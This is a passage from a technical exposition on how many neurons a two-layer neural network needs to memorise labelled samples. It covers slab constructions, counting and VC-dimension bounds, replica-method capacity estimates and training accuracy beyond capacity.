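4. Add up the outputs of all slabs and subtract 1/2. The sum is positive on every sample labelled +1 and equals −1/2 on the rest.

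Subtracting 1/2 takes one extra neuron with a constant output. If the last batch has fewer than d samples, many hyperplanes pass through all of them, and at least one of these hyperplanes contains no other samples.

The exclusive-or problem from the previous section shows how this works. The two inputs labelled +1, (0,0) and (1,1), lie on the line x₁ − x₂ = 0. The network

f(x) = ψ(x₁ − x₂ + ½) − ψ(x₁ − x₂ − ½) − ½

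equals ½ on both of them and −½ on (1,0) and (0,1). It uses two neurons and a constant, where the projection onto a line used four ReLUs.

At most half of the samples have the rarer label, so the construction needs at most ⌈n/(2d)⌉ slabs, with two threshold neurons for each. In the running example, 5,000 samples fill 50 slabs, which need 100 threshold neurons plus the constant neuron. The slabs are very thin because, with Gaussian inputs of length about 10, the nearest other sample is typically only about 0.0001 from a given hyperplane.

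Sakurai (1992), in *n-h-1 networks store no less n×h+1 examples*, raised the count slightly. A network with d inputs, m hidden threshold neurons and a bias on its output neuron can fit any labels on at least md + 1 samples in general position. With 100 hidden neurons and 100 inputs, that is 10,001 samples.

### ReLUs and real-valued labels

ReLUs can form slabs too. With z = u·x − b, the combination

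[max(0, z + τ) − 2 max(0, z) + max(0, z − τ)] / τ

is 1 on the hyperplane and falls to 0 at a distance of τ on either side. This takes three neurons per slab, so 150 ReLUs and a constant can fit any binary labels in the running example. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, had already extended Baum's idea to ReLU classifiers, using 4n/d neurons plus four for each class.

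Bubeck and colleagues went further and fitted arbitrary real labels with 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLUs. Inside each slab, their network outputs a linear function v·x instead of a constant, and v can be chosen to give each of the d samples its own value. To produce this function, they take two ReLUs whose weight vectors differ only by a tiny multiple of v:

[max(0, (u + δv)·x − c) − max(0, u·x − c)] / δ.

If δ is small enough that no sample changes sides, the pair outputs v·x for samples with u·x > c and 0 for the others. Subtracting a pair with c = b + τ from a pair with c = b − τ therefore gives v·x for samples inside the slab and 0 for those outside. Fitting the labels of the d samples in the slab requires v·x_i = y_i for each of them, which is a system of d linear equations in d unknowns and has a solution for random inputs.

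Every sample now needs to lie in a slab, since the network outputs 0 everywhere else. The running example therefore needs 100 slabs with four neurons each, or 400 ReLUs. Dividing by a tiny δ also makes the weights very large.

A similar trick works for smooth activations such as sigmoids. Two neurons with nearly equal weight vectors and opposite output weights approximate ψ′(w·x) v·x, where ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. The d entries of v can be set by solving linear equations, so m neurons provide md/2 adjustable numbers. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023) proved in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* that a network with an even number m of hidden neurons can fit any real labels exactly, for almost all sets of n inputs, if md ≥ 2n. This takes 200 neurons in the running example.

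The table compares these constructions for 10,000 samples. It leaves out the neuron with a constant output.

| Construction | Labels | Neurons, d = 100 | Neurons, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per sample | Any real values | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold slabs | Any binary labels | 100 | 10 |
| ReLU slabs, three neurons each | Any binary labels | 150 | 15 |
| Pairs of smooth neurons | Any real values | 200 | 20 |
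| ReLU slabs, four neurons each | Any real values | 400 | 40 |

The smaller networks need stronger assumptions about the inputs. With n neurons, distinct inputs are enough, while Baum's slabs rely on the inputs being in general position. Their first layer also has to depend on the labels, which determine the position of the slabs in Baum's network and v in the network of Bubeck and colleagues.

### What the input dimension contributes

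On a line, a threshold neuron can switch only once, which is why random labels there require about n/2 neurons. In d dimensions, a neuron can switch up to d times along a suitable curve. The moment curve, which consists of the points (t, t², …, t^d), makes this easy to see. A neuron with weights w_1, …, w_d and bias b switches where

w_1 t + w_2 t² + … + w_d t^d + b = 0.

A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so no hyperplane meets the curve more than d times. Samples on the curve are therefore in general position. It also follows that the prediction of a network with m threshold neurons can change at most md times along the curve. Kowalczyk's *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks* shows that the network can also produce every labelling with at most md changes.

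This proves that Baum's construction is essentially optimal for networks that must fit every labelling. For example, if the labels of 10,000 samples alternate along the curve, they change 9,999 times, and fitting them in 100 dimensions takes at least 100 threshold neurons.

Random labels change only about 5,000 times along this curve, so 50 neurons can memorise them about half the time and 51 can about 98% of the time. The network therefore memorises roughly two samples per first-layer weight, as a single neuron does. It can produce exactly as many labellings of these samples as one neuron with md inputs and a bias. The count can differ for other inputs in general position. Kowalczyk suspected that the moment curve is among the hardest arrangements, so the capacity for Gaussian inputs could be higher.

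A higher input dimension reduces the number of neurons needed but not the number of weights. In the worst case, memorising 10,000 samples requires 1,000 threshold neurons in 10 dimensions and 10 neurons in 1,000 dimensions. Both networks have about 10,000 first-layer weights. In 9,999 dimensions, a single neuron with a bias is enough.

Without assumptions about the inputs, a higher dimension doesn't help, because all the samples may lie on one line. Sontag's *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* shows that m threshold neurons are guaranteed to fit every labelling of at most m + 1 distinct samples, whatever the value of d. For m sigmoid neurons, the limit is at least 2m samples. For exact real labels, Yun and colleagues proved that for any n > m + 2, there is a dataset that a network with m ReLUs cannot fit. Along a line, such a network is piecewise linear with at most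 m bends, too few to fit values that alternately rise and fall from one sample to the next. The rule of one neuron per sample is therefore nearly optimal for ReLUs if the inputs only have to be distinct.

### How few neurons could be enough

Counting parameters gives a nearly correct estimate of the width needed to fit real labels exactly. Madden and Thrampoulidis proved that if the activation is continuously differentiable and the parameter count m(d + 2) is less than n, then for any inputs, some labels cannot be fitted exactly. In the running example, a network with 98 neurons has 9,996 parameters, fewer than the number of samples, so at least 99 neurons are needed. Since 200 are enough, the estimate is correct to within a factor of about two. The differentiability condition excludes functions like Peano's space-filling curve, which is continuous and covers a whole square using a single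 parameter.

Binary labels require a different argument because the network only has to get the signs right. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*, proved that a network with too few parameters must fail on some labelling of some datasets in general position. These datasets fill whole regions of the space of possible inputs. Siegel (2023), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, states that networks with piecewise polynomial activations, including ReLU, need at least (n − 1)/2 parameters to avoid such failures on n samples. For 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, that is 5,000 parameters, or 50 neurons. The smallest ReLU network that can fit every labelling of every dataset of this size in general position therefore has between 50 and 151 neurons.

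These bounds concern the hardest labels. A bound for random labels comes from counting the labellings the network can produce. By Cover's theorem, one threshold neuron with a bias can split the 10,000 samples in at most about 10²⁴² ways. With 12 hidden neurons, the output neuron can combine the splits in fewer than 10⁴⁰ ways, so the whole network can produce at most about 10²⁹⁴⁵ labellings. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ possible labellings, so the chance that the network can fit random labels is no more than about one in 10⁶⁵. In practice, fitting them therefore requires at least 13 hidden threshold neurons, wherever the inputs lie.

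Baum used the same kind of counting argument to show that networks of threshold neurons need at least about n/log₂ n weights to fit arbitrary labels. With one hidden layer, this requires about n/(d log₂ n) hidden neurons, or about 8 in the running example. The cruder formula gives a lower number but has the same form, n/d divided by a logarithm.

Memory capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, so bounds on the VC dimension lead to a similar result for ReLUs. Vershynin notes that a threshold network with P weights has a VC dimension of at most order P log P. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds* (2017) proves an upper bound for ReLU networks of order P log P times the number of layers. For a two-layer network of either kind, n can therefore be at most of order md log(md).

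The VC dimension cannot be used to remove this logarithm, because it depends on the most favourable set of inputs. Kowalczyk notes that when m and d are large, the network can fit every labelling of some sets of more than 2(md + 1) samples. But it cannot fit this many samples per weight for every set in general position, and points on the moment curve are a counterexample.

### How labels can hide in the digits of a weight

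The number of parameters limits how many samples a network of threshold neurons or ReLUs can memorise, because each neuron can make only a limited number of splits. Networks with other activations can have no such limit. Sontag's example is a single neuron that computes sin(γz_i), where z_i is the projection of sample i onto a line. If no z_i is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, then for any list of signs, some value of γ produces it, so this neuron can fit any number of samples by adjusting one weight.

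As γ grows, the signs run through random-looking patterns, so finding a particular one of the 2ⁿ possible patterns takes about 2ⁿ attempts. For 10,000 samples, γ would be of order 10³⁰¹⁰ and would need about 10,000 binary digits, so the neuron's single weight would contain as much information as all the labels together.

Limited precision rules this out. Baum pointed out that if each weight can take only G values, a network needs at least n/log₂ G weights to produce all labellings of n samples. With 16 bits per weight, 10,000 labels require at least 625 weights, which is 7 neurons in 100 dimensions. With one bit per weight, the same labels require at least 10,000 weights.

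Montanari and Zhong proved a related bound for weights that can vary continuously. They consider Gaussian inputs with random labels, and allow neither the length of any w_j nor the root-mean-square output weight to exceed L. They count a sample as correct only if its output has the right sign by a margin, y_i f(x_i) > δ. To label noticeably more than half of the samples correctly in this sense, the network must satisfy

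n ≤ C md log(Ld/δ)

for some constant C. If L and 1/δ grow no faster than a power of d, n can be at most of order md log d.

The proof replaces the continuous weights with a fine grid. Two networks near the same grid point have almost the same outputs, so roughly (Ld/δ)^(md) networks differ by more than the margin. The chance that any given one of them matches well over half of the random labels is exponentially small in n. One of them can therefore be expected to succeed only if n is at most of order md log(Ld/δ), the logarithm of the number of networks.

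Unlike the worst-case bounds, this one also limits partial memorisation. With far more than md log d samples, a network with such weights cannot reach even 60% training accuracy with that margin. Montanari and Zhong note that a network with a sawtooth-shaped activation can fit far more than md samples if margins can be arbitrarily small, so the bound needs the margin condition and must become infinite as δ approaches zero.

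### Inputs of ±1

Inputs with coordinates of ±1 violate general position because many of them lie on hyperplanes such as x₁ = 1, but in high dimensions this hardly affects Baum's construction, which doesn't need to use those hyperplanes. It only requires that the hyperplanes through its own batches contain no samples with the other label. In 100 dimensions, a hyperplane through 100 random ±1 inputs practically never contains another of the 10,000 samples, so about 100 threshold neurons are still enough.

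In low dimensions, such coincidences are unavoidable. In three dimensions, for example, the eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube, and a plane through three corners of a face also passes through the fourth.

Unlike random labels, structured labels can have a pattern that lets a network fit them with far fewer than n/d neurons. One example is labelling all 1,024 inputs with ten ±1 coordinates by whether the number of −1s is even or odd. Parallel hyperplanes separate the inputs with different numbers of −1s, so ten threshold neurons and a constant can fit all the labels, even though n/d is about 102.

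Repeated inputs with opposite labels are a more serious obstacle. Suppose the input (+1, −1, +1) occurs three times, twice with label +1 and once with label −1. Any network gives all three samples the same label, so it gets at most two right. A network achieves the highest possible training accuracy by predicting the majority label for every distinct input.

With ±1 coordinates there are only 2^d distinct inputs, so repeats are common when d is small. The table gives the expected maximum for 10,000 random inputs with random labels, at any network width.

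| Input dimension (d) | Possible inputs | Highest training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 82% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 93% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100% |

In 20 dimensions, about 48 pairs of the 10,000 samples have the same input, and about half of these pairs have opposite labels. The network can't fit both samples in such a pair, so these pairs cause about 24 errors. In 100 dimensions, the chance of any repeated input is about 4 in 10²³.

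The same limit applies to different inputs that a network treats as identical by design. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) studies image classifiers whose output does not change when an image shifts horizontally or vertically. Such a classifier cannot fit opposite labels on two shifted copies of one image, so images count as separate samples only if they differ by more than a shift.

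### What a second hidden layer changes

With two hidden layers, the number of neurons no longer has to depend on the input dimension. Yun and colleagues proved that two ReLU layers of about 2√n neurons each can fit any real labels between −1 and +1 on n distinct inputs. For 10,000 samples, that is 200 neurons per layer, or 400 in total. The single-layer ReLU construction for real labels also needs 400 neurons when those samples have 100 dimensions. But the two-layer version still works if all the samples lie on a line, where a single hidden layer would need almost 10,000 neurons.

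The difference comes from the connections between the hidden layers. Two layers of 200 neurons have 40,000 such connections, regardless of the input dimension, so the network has more weights than labels even though it has far fewer neurons than samples. Yun and colleagues also showed that a width of order √n is necessary. With 10,000 samples, a network with two layers of 70 ReLUs cannot memorise some datasets.

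Networks with many layers can memorise n random labels with fewer than n weights if the inputs are not too close together. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, project the samples onto a line and divide them into blocks. For each block, they encode the samples' positions and labels in the binary digits of two large integers. Later layers extract these digits and look up the current input's label. If the distances between inputs shrink no faster than a power of 1/n, about √n parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors. These parameters need high precision, since a single number has to hold many labels. Siegel proved that at least n/6 parameters are necessary if the network must handle distances that are exponentially small in n.

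## The capacity threshold for random labels

About 27 ReLU neurons should be able to memorise 10,000 random labels in 100 dimensions. This estimate is unproven and follows from a capacity of 3.812 labels per first-layer weight, which Nishiyama and Ohzeki calculated with the replica method. The number of ReLU neurons needed to guarantee a fit for even the hardest labels is proven to be between 50 and 151, so typical labels are much easier to fit.

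### Why typical labels allow a sharper answer

A worst-case bound depends on the hardest labelling of the hardest inputs, and there is no general way to find these for a given network. For random data, it is enough to track the volume of weights that fit the data. Each new sample multiplies this volume by some factor, so its logarithm is a sum of n terms. In a large network the random differences between these terms should average out, so almost all datasets of the same size have about the same log-volume per weight. The volume then vanishes at a definite load, whereas worst-case arguments often give the threshold only to an order of magnitude.

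The capacity for random labels is at most twice the VC dimension, as Nishiyama and Ohzeki note. A network with VC dimension D can produce at most as many labellings of n samples as there are sequences of n coin flips with no more than D heads. When n is well above 2D, these are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so the network almost certainly cannot fit random labels. A single neuron reaches this limit, with a VC dimension of d and a capacity of 2d samples.

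Their own value of α_c applies to Gaussian inputs and to networks with no biases, weight vectors of equal length, and output weights fixed at ±1, half of each sign. They take d to infinity first and then m, so the result depends only on the activation.

### Tree networks and fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, every neuron receives all d input coordinates. Baldassi and colleagues studied a sparser design, the tree network, in which each neuron receives only its own d/m coordinates, so there are d first-layer weights and the load is n/d. Physicists often start with trees because Gaussian inputs to different neurons are then independent, which simplifies the calculation.

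A tree stores far fewer labels in total. With ReLUs, a wide tree can memorise about 2.65 labels per weight, or 265 labels in 100 dimensions. Adding neurons does not help because the number of weights stays the same. Memorising 10,000 labels would require inputs with about 3,800 dimensions. Comparing capacity per weight still shows what neurons gain from reading the same inputs.

### The volume of fitting weights

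The calculation extends Gardner's method from one neuron to many. V is now the fraction of all allowed first-layer weights that fit the data, and each of the k replicas is a whole network:

1. Average V^k over random data. With Gaussian inputs, the numbers w_j·x in all k networks are jointly Gaussian, so the average depends only on the dot products between weight vectors.
2. Describe these dot products by three overlaps, scaled so that identical vectors have an overlap of 1. The overlap q compares a neuron in one network with the same neuron in another, c compares two different neurons in one network, and r compares different neurons in different networks. For c and r, multiply each weight vector by its output weight first.
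3. Assume replica symmetry, so that q and r are the same for every pair of replicas, and let k shrink to zero. This gives the typical ln V as a function of the overlaps.
4. Find the overlaps at which this function is stationary, and raise the load until q reaches 1. At that point only a single set of weights fits, and V is zero.

The solution has c = −1/(m−1) and r = −q/(m−1) at every load, so only q changes as the dataset grows.

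With ReLUs, q stays at 0 up to a load of about 0.897. Swapping two neurons with the same output weight does not change the network's predictions, and at low loads a network can move gradually from one arrangement of its neurons to the swapped one while still fitting all the labels. A neuron's weights in one solution therefore give no information about its weights in another. Above 0.897, the set of weights that fit the labels splits into disjoint parts with different arrangements. In the running example, this happens when the width falls below about 111 neurons. For erf, an S-shaped activation similar to a sigmoid, the change is abrupt and comes only at a load of about 4.142.

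### How the neurons divide the labour

Because c is negative, the weight vectors of neurons with the same output weight point slightly away from each other. For m vectors of equal length, −1/(m−1) is the lowest overlap that every pair can share. At this value, the sum Σ a_j w_j is zero, because its squared length is proportional to m + m(m−1)c.

For ReLUs the effect is easy to see, since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The network's output is therefore

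f(x) = ½ (Σ a_j w_j)·x + ½ Σ a_j |w_j·x|.

The first term is what a single linear neuron would compute. On its own, it could memorise only about 2d labels, or 200 in the running example. Yet if the weight vectors were perpendicular, this term would account for 73% of the variance of f(x). When it is cancelled, the second term determines the predicted label, and that term can use all md weights.

Urbanczik gives a similar explanation for networks of sign neurons, which output +1 or −1 and decide by majority vote. If their weight vectors are perpendicular, one neuron with the weights Σ w_j agrees with the network on about 80% of random inputs, however wide the network is, so the network behaves much like one neuron and makes poor use of its other weights. If the vectors have the negative overlaps found at capacity, no single neuron predicts the output of a wide network better than chance.

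Nishiyama and Ohzeki interpret the negative overlaps as a sign that different neurons memorise different samples. The neurons of a tree cannot cancel their linear parts through negative overlaps, because no two of them share an input coordinate.

### The replica-symmetric formula

For a single neuron, the capacity of 2 came from a sum that behaves like (2 − α)/(4(1−q)) near q = 1. The calculation for a wide two-layer network has the same form, except that the term for the samples replaces q with Q, the correlation between the outputs of two fitting networks on the same random input.

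For a single neuron, Q equals q. In a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, the outputs differ more than the weights do, and close to q = 1

1 − Q ≈ s(1 − q),

where the factor s depends on the activation. If two fully connected ReLU networks have q = 0.99, for example, the correlation between their outputs is only about 0.974. The sum now behaves like (2 − α/s)/(4(1−q)), so the capacity is 2s. For fully connected networks this is

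α_c = 2 (E[ψ′(z)²] − E[ψ′(z)]²) / (Var[ψ(z)] − E[ψ′(z)]²),

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. The quantity E[ψ′(z)]² is the variance of each neuron's linear part, which drops out because the neurons cancel it. Omitting this term from both the numerator and the denominator gives the capacity of a tree, which Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan had derived earlier.

A ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so E[ψ′(z)²] and E[ψ′(z)] are both 1/2. Its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The capacities are

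- 2(1/2 − 1/4) / (0.341 − 1/4) = 2π/(π − 2) ≈ 5.504 for a fully connected network,
- 2(1/2) / 0.341 = 2π/(π − 1) ≈ 2.934 for a tree.

The quadratic activation ψ(z) = z² has an average slope of zero, so there is no linear part to cancel, and both kinds of network have a replica-symmetric capacity of 4.

### Why the corrected values are lower

Replica symmetry is the assumption that all pairs of fitting networks are about equally similar, as they would be if the fitting weights formed one connected region. This is correct for a single neuron, because the region is convex. In a two-layer network, the region breaks up into separate clusters as the load rises. An average overlap well below 1 can then come from many tiny clusters that lie far apart. The replica-symmetric formula gives the volume of one large region with the same overlap, so it overestimates the volume.

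One-step symmetry breaking uses two overlaps instead, q₁ for networks in the same cluster and q₀ for networks in different clusters. The volume vanishes when q₁ reaches 1, meaning that the clusters have shrunk to points, even if q₀ is still smaller. In the tree calculation that Urbanczik presents, the typical log-volume is a minimum over q₀, q₁ and one further parameter. Setting q₀ equal to q₁ recovers the replica-symmetric formula, so letting them differ can lower the minimum but not raise it, and a lower volume vanishes at a lower load.

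For fully connected ReLU networks, the correction reduces the capacity from 5.504 to 3.812. The correction is this large partly because replica symmetry fails early, at a load of 0.897, which is also where the swapped arrangements separate. In ReLU trees, replica symmetry holds up to a load of 1.721, and the correction is smaller.

The clusters may themselves consist of smaller clusters, and those of still smaller ones. In *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025) allowed for an unlimited hierarchy, known as full symmetry breaking, and approximated it numerically with 100 steps. To locate the capacity, they calculated how fast ln V falls when the network has to get every label right by a slightly larger margin. The inverse of this rate approaches zero near capacity. Their numerical results there closely follow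 a straight line, which they extended to zero, but nobody has proved that the relationship must be linear.

The table lists capacities per first-layer weight. The values for fully connected networks come from Nishiyama and Ohzeki, and most of those for tree networks come from Annesi and colleagues. Swish is a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU. A dash means these papers give no value.

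| Network and activation | Replica-symmetric | One step | Full symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | 5.504 | 3.812 | – |
| Fully connected, erf | 7.223 | 4.186 | – |
| Fully connected, quadratic | 4 | 3.375 | – |
| Tree, ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Tree, erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Tree, tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Tree, Swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
| Tree, quadratic | 4 | 3.375 | – |

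In trees, the steps after the first lower the capacity by at most about 0.5%. They may matter more in fully connected networks, where the first step removes 31% of the ReLU capacity, compared with 9% in trees. The true capacity of a fully connected ReLU network is therefore probably somewhat below 3.812.

### Threshold neurons

As width increases, the capacity per weight stays bounded for ReLUs and other continuous activations like those in the table, but grows without limit for sign neurons, which are equivalent to threshold neurons up to a constant. The output of a sign neuron jumps between two values, so a small change in the weights flips some outputs, and 1 − Q shrinks only in proportion to √(1−q). In a wide tree of sign neurons, for example, an overlap of q = 0.99 gives an output correlation of only 0.91. This square-root scaling makes the factor s infinite, so the formula for continuous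 activations does not apply.

The capacity at a large but finite width requires a separate calculation. Urbanczik gives the leading terms

- (16/π) √(ln m) for trees,
- (16/(π − 2)) √(ln m) for fully connected networks.

Negative overlaps between the neurons' weight vectors again explain the difference. If these vectors had to be perpendicular, a fully connected network would have the same capacity as a tree network.

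The capacity calculation has to include replica symmetry breaking. The replica-symmetric calculation predicts a capacity that grows like √m, but Mitchison and Durbin proved in 1989 that a tree's capacity per weight can grow no faster than log m. Growth like √(ln m) is compatible with that bound.

The leading terms are of little use at ordinary widths. The expression for fully connected networks suggests that six neurons are enough for 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions. Counting the possible labellings shows that fitting random labels in practice takes at least 13 neurons, so a network this narrow must be far from the limit the expression describes.

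### Rigorous bounds

Upper bounds close to the replica values exist only for treelike networks. *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer* (Stojnic, 2023) derived bounds for sign neurons that exactly match the replica-symmetric predictions. For networks with up to five neurons, these bounds improve on those from 1989. *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons* (2023) then lowered them substantially.

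*Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (Stojnic, 2024) extended the method to ReLU and quadratic activations, for any even number of neurons. Suppose that, for one random sample, the m neurons receive independent standard Gaussian numbers. Let D² be the average of the smallest squared distance these numbers must move to give the network's output the right sign. The distance is zero if the sign is already right. The paper proves that a large tree cannot fit random labels at a load above 1/D². With linear neurons, D² is 1/2, so the bound is 2. This is the exact capacity, because the network then computes a linear function.

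For ReLU trees, the bound is 3.810 with two neurons and 3.066 with four, and it approaches 2.934 as the width grows. A refined bound for quadratic activations is 4.065 with two neurons and 3.657 with four. These bounds fall as the width increases, unlike those for sign neurons, which rise.

A companion paper, *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* (Stojnic, 2024), estimates the capacity of very wide trees at successive levels of refinement. For ReLUs, the first three levels give 2.934, 2.664 and 2.653. The first two equal the replica-symmetric and one-step values, and the third is just above the 2.650 that Annesi and colleagues later found. For quadratic activations, the estimates are 4, 3.375 and 3.367. The last value should also hold for fully connected networks, because the two calculations coincide when the activation has no linear part.

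The level-by-level theorem assumes technical conditions, so it provides weaker support than the fixed-width bounds. Nishiyama and Ohzeki are cautious about this whole line of work, describing it as a series of preprints "asserting proof" that the replica values are upper bounds.

Stojnic leaves fully connected networks to later papers. For such networks, the slab construction with three ReLUs per slab guarantees a load of about 2/3 if biases and output weights are adjustable, and the VC dimension limits the load to order log(md). The value of 3.812 lies between these bounds, but they are too far apart to confirm it.

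A proof for a related model shows that replica symmetry can be valid without convexity. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) studied linear networks that have to match each input to its own target among many candidates. The problem is not convex when the hidden layer is narrower than the input, but they proved that the replica-symmetric capacity is still exact if every input has a separate set of candidates. For ReLU networks with binary labels, replica symmetry fails, so a proof would have to deal with the clusters.

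### From capacity to width

In the running example, the load of 100/m falls below 3.812 once m exceeds 26.2, so the estimate for ReLU is 27 neurons, or 28 if exactly half of the output weights must be positive. The one-step capacities of the other activations give 24 neurons for erf and 30 for the quadratic activation. Without the correction for symmetry breaking, the ReLU estimate would be 19.

A network with 27 neurons has 2,700 first-layer weights, so it would memorise 3.7 labels per weight. By Cover's theorem, a linear model with 2,700 fixed features in general position could memorise only about 5,400 labels, or two per weight. By this estimate, adapting the hidden layer to the labels nearly doubles the number of labels memorised per parameter.

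The estimate assumes that d is much larger than m and that m is large. With 100 input dimensions and 27 neurons, d is only 3.7 times m, so the example is at the edge of this range. In 1,000 dimensions the same capacity would imply three neurons, too few to treat the width as infinite. In 10 dimensions it would imply 263 neurons, far more than the number of input dimensions. The ratio of d to m may not matter much for ReLUs, since in the paper's training experiments networks stopped fitting the labels perfectly at a load of about 2.5 whether d was half of m or 50 times m.

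Fixing the output weights probably has little effect on capacity. Training them would add m parameters to the md in the first layer, an increase of 1% in the example. The effect would be noticeable only if very unequal output weights worked better than equal ones.

The inputs do not have to be exactly Gaussian either. Baldassi and colleagues used coordinates of ±1 and obtained the same replica-symmetric and one-step capacities for ReLU trees. But the calculation requires the inputs to spread through all d dimensions. If the 10,000 samples lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, each neuron would effectively have 50 weights instead of 100, and the estimate would rise from 27 neurons to 53.

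## Training accuracy when the samples exceed capacity

When there are too many samples for any weights to fit every random label, the best possible training accuracy falls gradually from 1 towards 1/2 as the sample count grows. For a network with m neurons and d inputs trained on n samples, the excess over 1/2 eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to √(md/n). In the running example of 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, the best single neuron gets about 54% to 63% of the labels right.

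### Why the decline is gradual

The chance of a perfect fit drops abruptly at capacity because a single wrong label counts as a failure. With 100 inputs and 300 samples, a single neuron has almost no chance of a perfect fit, but it can memorise about 200 labels and get half of the other 100 right by luck, which gives about 250 correct labels, or 83%.

On average, the best training accuracy a network can reach does not rise as random samples are added. The accuracy of the best weights for n + 1 samples equals the average of those weights' accuracies on the n + 1 subsets that leave out one sample. Other weights may do better on any of these subsets, so the best accuracy for n samples is, on average, at least as high as for n + 1.

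The best accuracy is at least 1/2 as long as the output weights can change sign. Reversing all their signs turns every wrong prediction into a correct one and vice versa, so either the original network or the reversed one gets at least half of the labels right.

### Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity R measures how well a class of classifiers can match random labels. If ŷ_i is the label, +1 or −1, that the network predicts for sample i, then

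R = E[max (1/n) Σ y_i ŷ_i],

where the maximum is over all settings of the weights and E is the average over random labels and inputs.

The product y_i ŷ_i is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. If a share A of the predictions is correct, the products average A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1. The weights that maximise this average also maximise the accuracy, so

average best accuracy = (1 + R)/2.

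R is 1 if the network can fit every labelling and approaches 0 as the best accuracy approaches chance. For example, a neuron with two inputs and no bias can produce 8 of the 16 labellings of four samples. Each of the other eight differs from one of the first eight in a single label, so the neuron can get three of its four labels right. The average best accuracy is therefore 7/8, and R is 3/4.

The identity holds only for predictions of ±1. Some definitions of R use the network's real-valued output instead, and then doubling the output weights doubles R without changing the accuracy.

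Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* that physicists had long been calculating R in another form, as the ground-state energy of a system whose energy is the number of errors. This ground-state energy is the smallest possible number of errors, which averages n(1 − R)/2. The replica method can therefore provide values of R as well as capacities.

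R is an average over labellings, but the best accuracy varies little from one labelling to another. Changing one label changes the highest possible number of correct predictions by at most one, which limits the standard deviation of the best accuracy to 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 samples.

R is harder to measure because it depends on the best weights. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (Becker and Risse, 2024) estimates it from the accuracy that training reaches on random labels, but notes that training may not find those weights. Such estimates therefore tend to be too low.

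### An upper bound from counting labellings

A network that can produce only Π different labellings of its n inputs has an average best accuracy of at most

½ + ½ √(2 ln Π / n).

To see why, fix one of these labellings and let S be the number of labels it gets right minus the number it gets wrong. S is a sum of n independent coin flips worth ±1, so for any positive t the average of e^(tS) is cosh(t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(nt²/2). For the best of the Π labellings, e^(tS) is at most the sum of e^(tS) over all of them. Averaging and taking logarithms gives

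t E[max S] ≤ ln Π + nt²/2.

With t = √(2 ln Π / n), the average of max S is at most √(2n ln Π). Dividing by n gives a bound on R, which the identity above converts into a bound on accuracy.

In the running example, a single neuron can produce about 10²⁴⁰ labellings. The natural logarithm of this number is about 553, so the neuron's best training accuracy is at most about 0.67.

For a network of threshold neurons, multiplying the counts for the individual neurons gives an upper bound on Π. For 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, the resulting upper bound on accuracy is 74% with two hidden neurons, 83% with four and 97% with eight. With nine or more, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

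Each neuron can split the samples in roughly (en/d)^d ways at most, where e is 2.718. If m is well below d, the output neuron adds little, so ln Π is at most about md ln(en/d). The excess over 1/2 is then at most about

√(md ln(en/d) / (2n)),

which is √(md/n) up to a logarithm.

For ReLUs, a similar bound follows from the VC dimension D. Abbara and colleagues cite the general bound that R is at most a constant times √(D/n). Since D is at most of order md log(md) for a two-layer ReLU network, the excess shrinks at least as fast as √(md/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

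If every weight of a single neuron must be +1 or −1, the bound has no logarithm, because there are only 2^d possible weight vectors. R is then at most 1.18 √(d/n), which limits the accuracy in the running example to 56%.

### Storing some samples or nudging all of them

A single neuron can memorise about 2d samples perfectly and ignore the rest. Its predictions on the ignored samples do not depend on their labels, so half of them are right by luck. The accuracy is

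(2d + (n − 2d)/2) / n = ½ + d/n,

or 0.51 in the running example, where the neuron stores 200 labels and guesses 4,900 others correctly.

The alternative is to add up all inputs, each multiplied by its label:

w = Σ y_i x_i.

This is known as Hebb's rule. Sample k gets the right label if y_k w·x_k is positive, and this number has two parts:

y_k w·x_k = x_k·x_k + Σ_{i≠k} y_i y_k x_i·x_k.

The first part is the sample's own contribution. It always favours the correct label and is close to d for Gaussian inputs. The second part comes from the other n − 1 samples. Each of them adds a random number with mean 0 and variance d, so together they act as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about √(nd). The label is correct unless the noise is below −d, so the accuracy is about

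Φ(d/√(nd)) = Φ(√(d/n)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. In the running example this is Φ(0.1), or 0.54. The rule gets about 400 more labels right than chance would, compared with 100 for storing.

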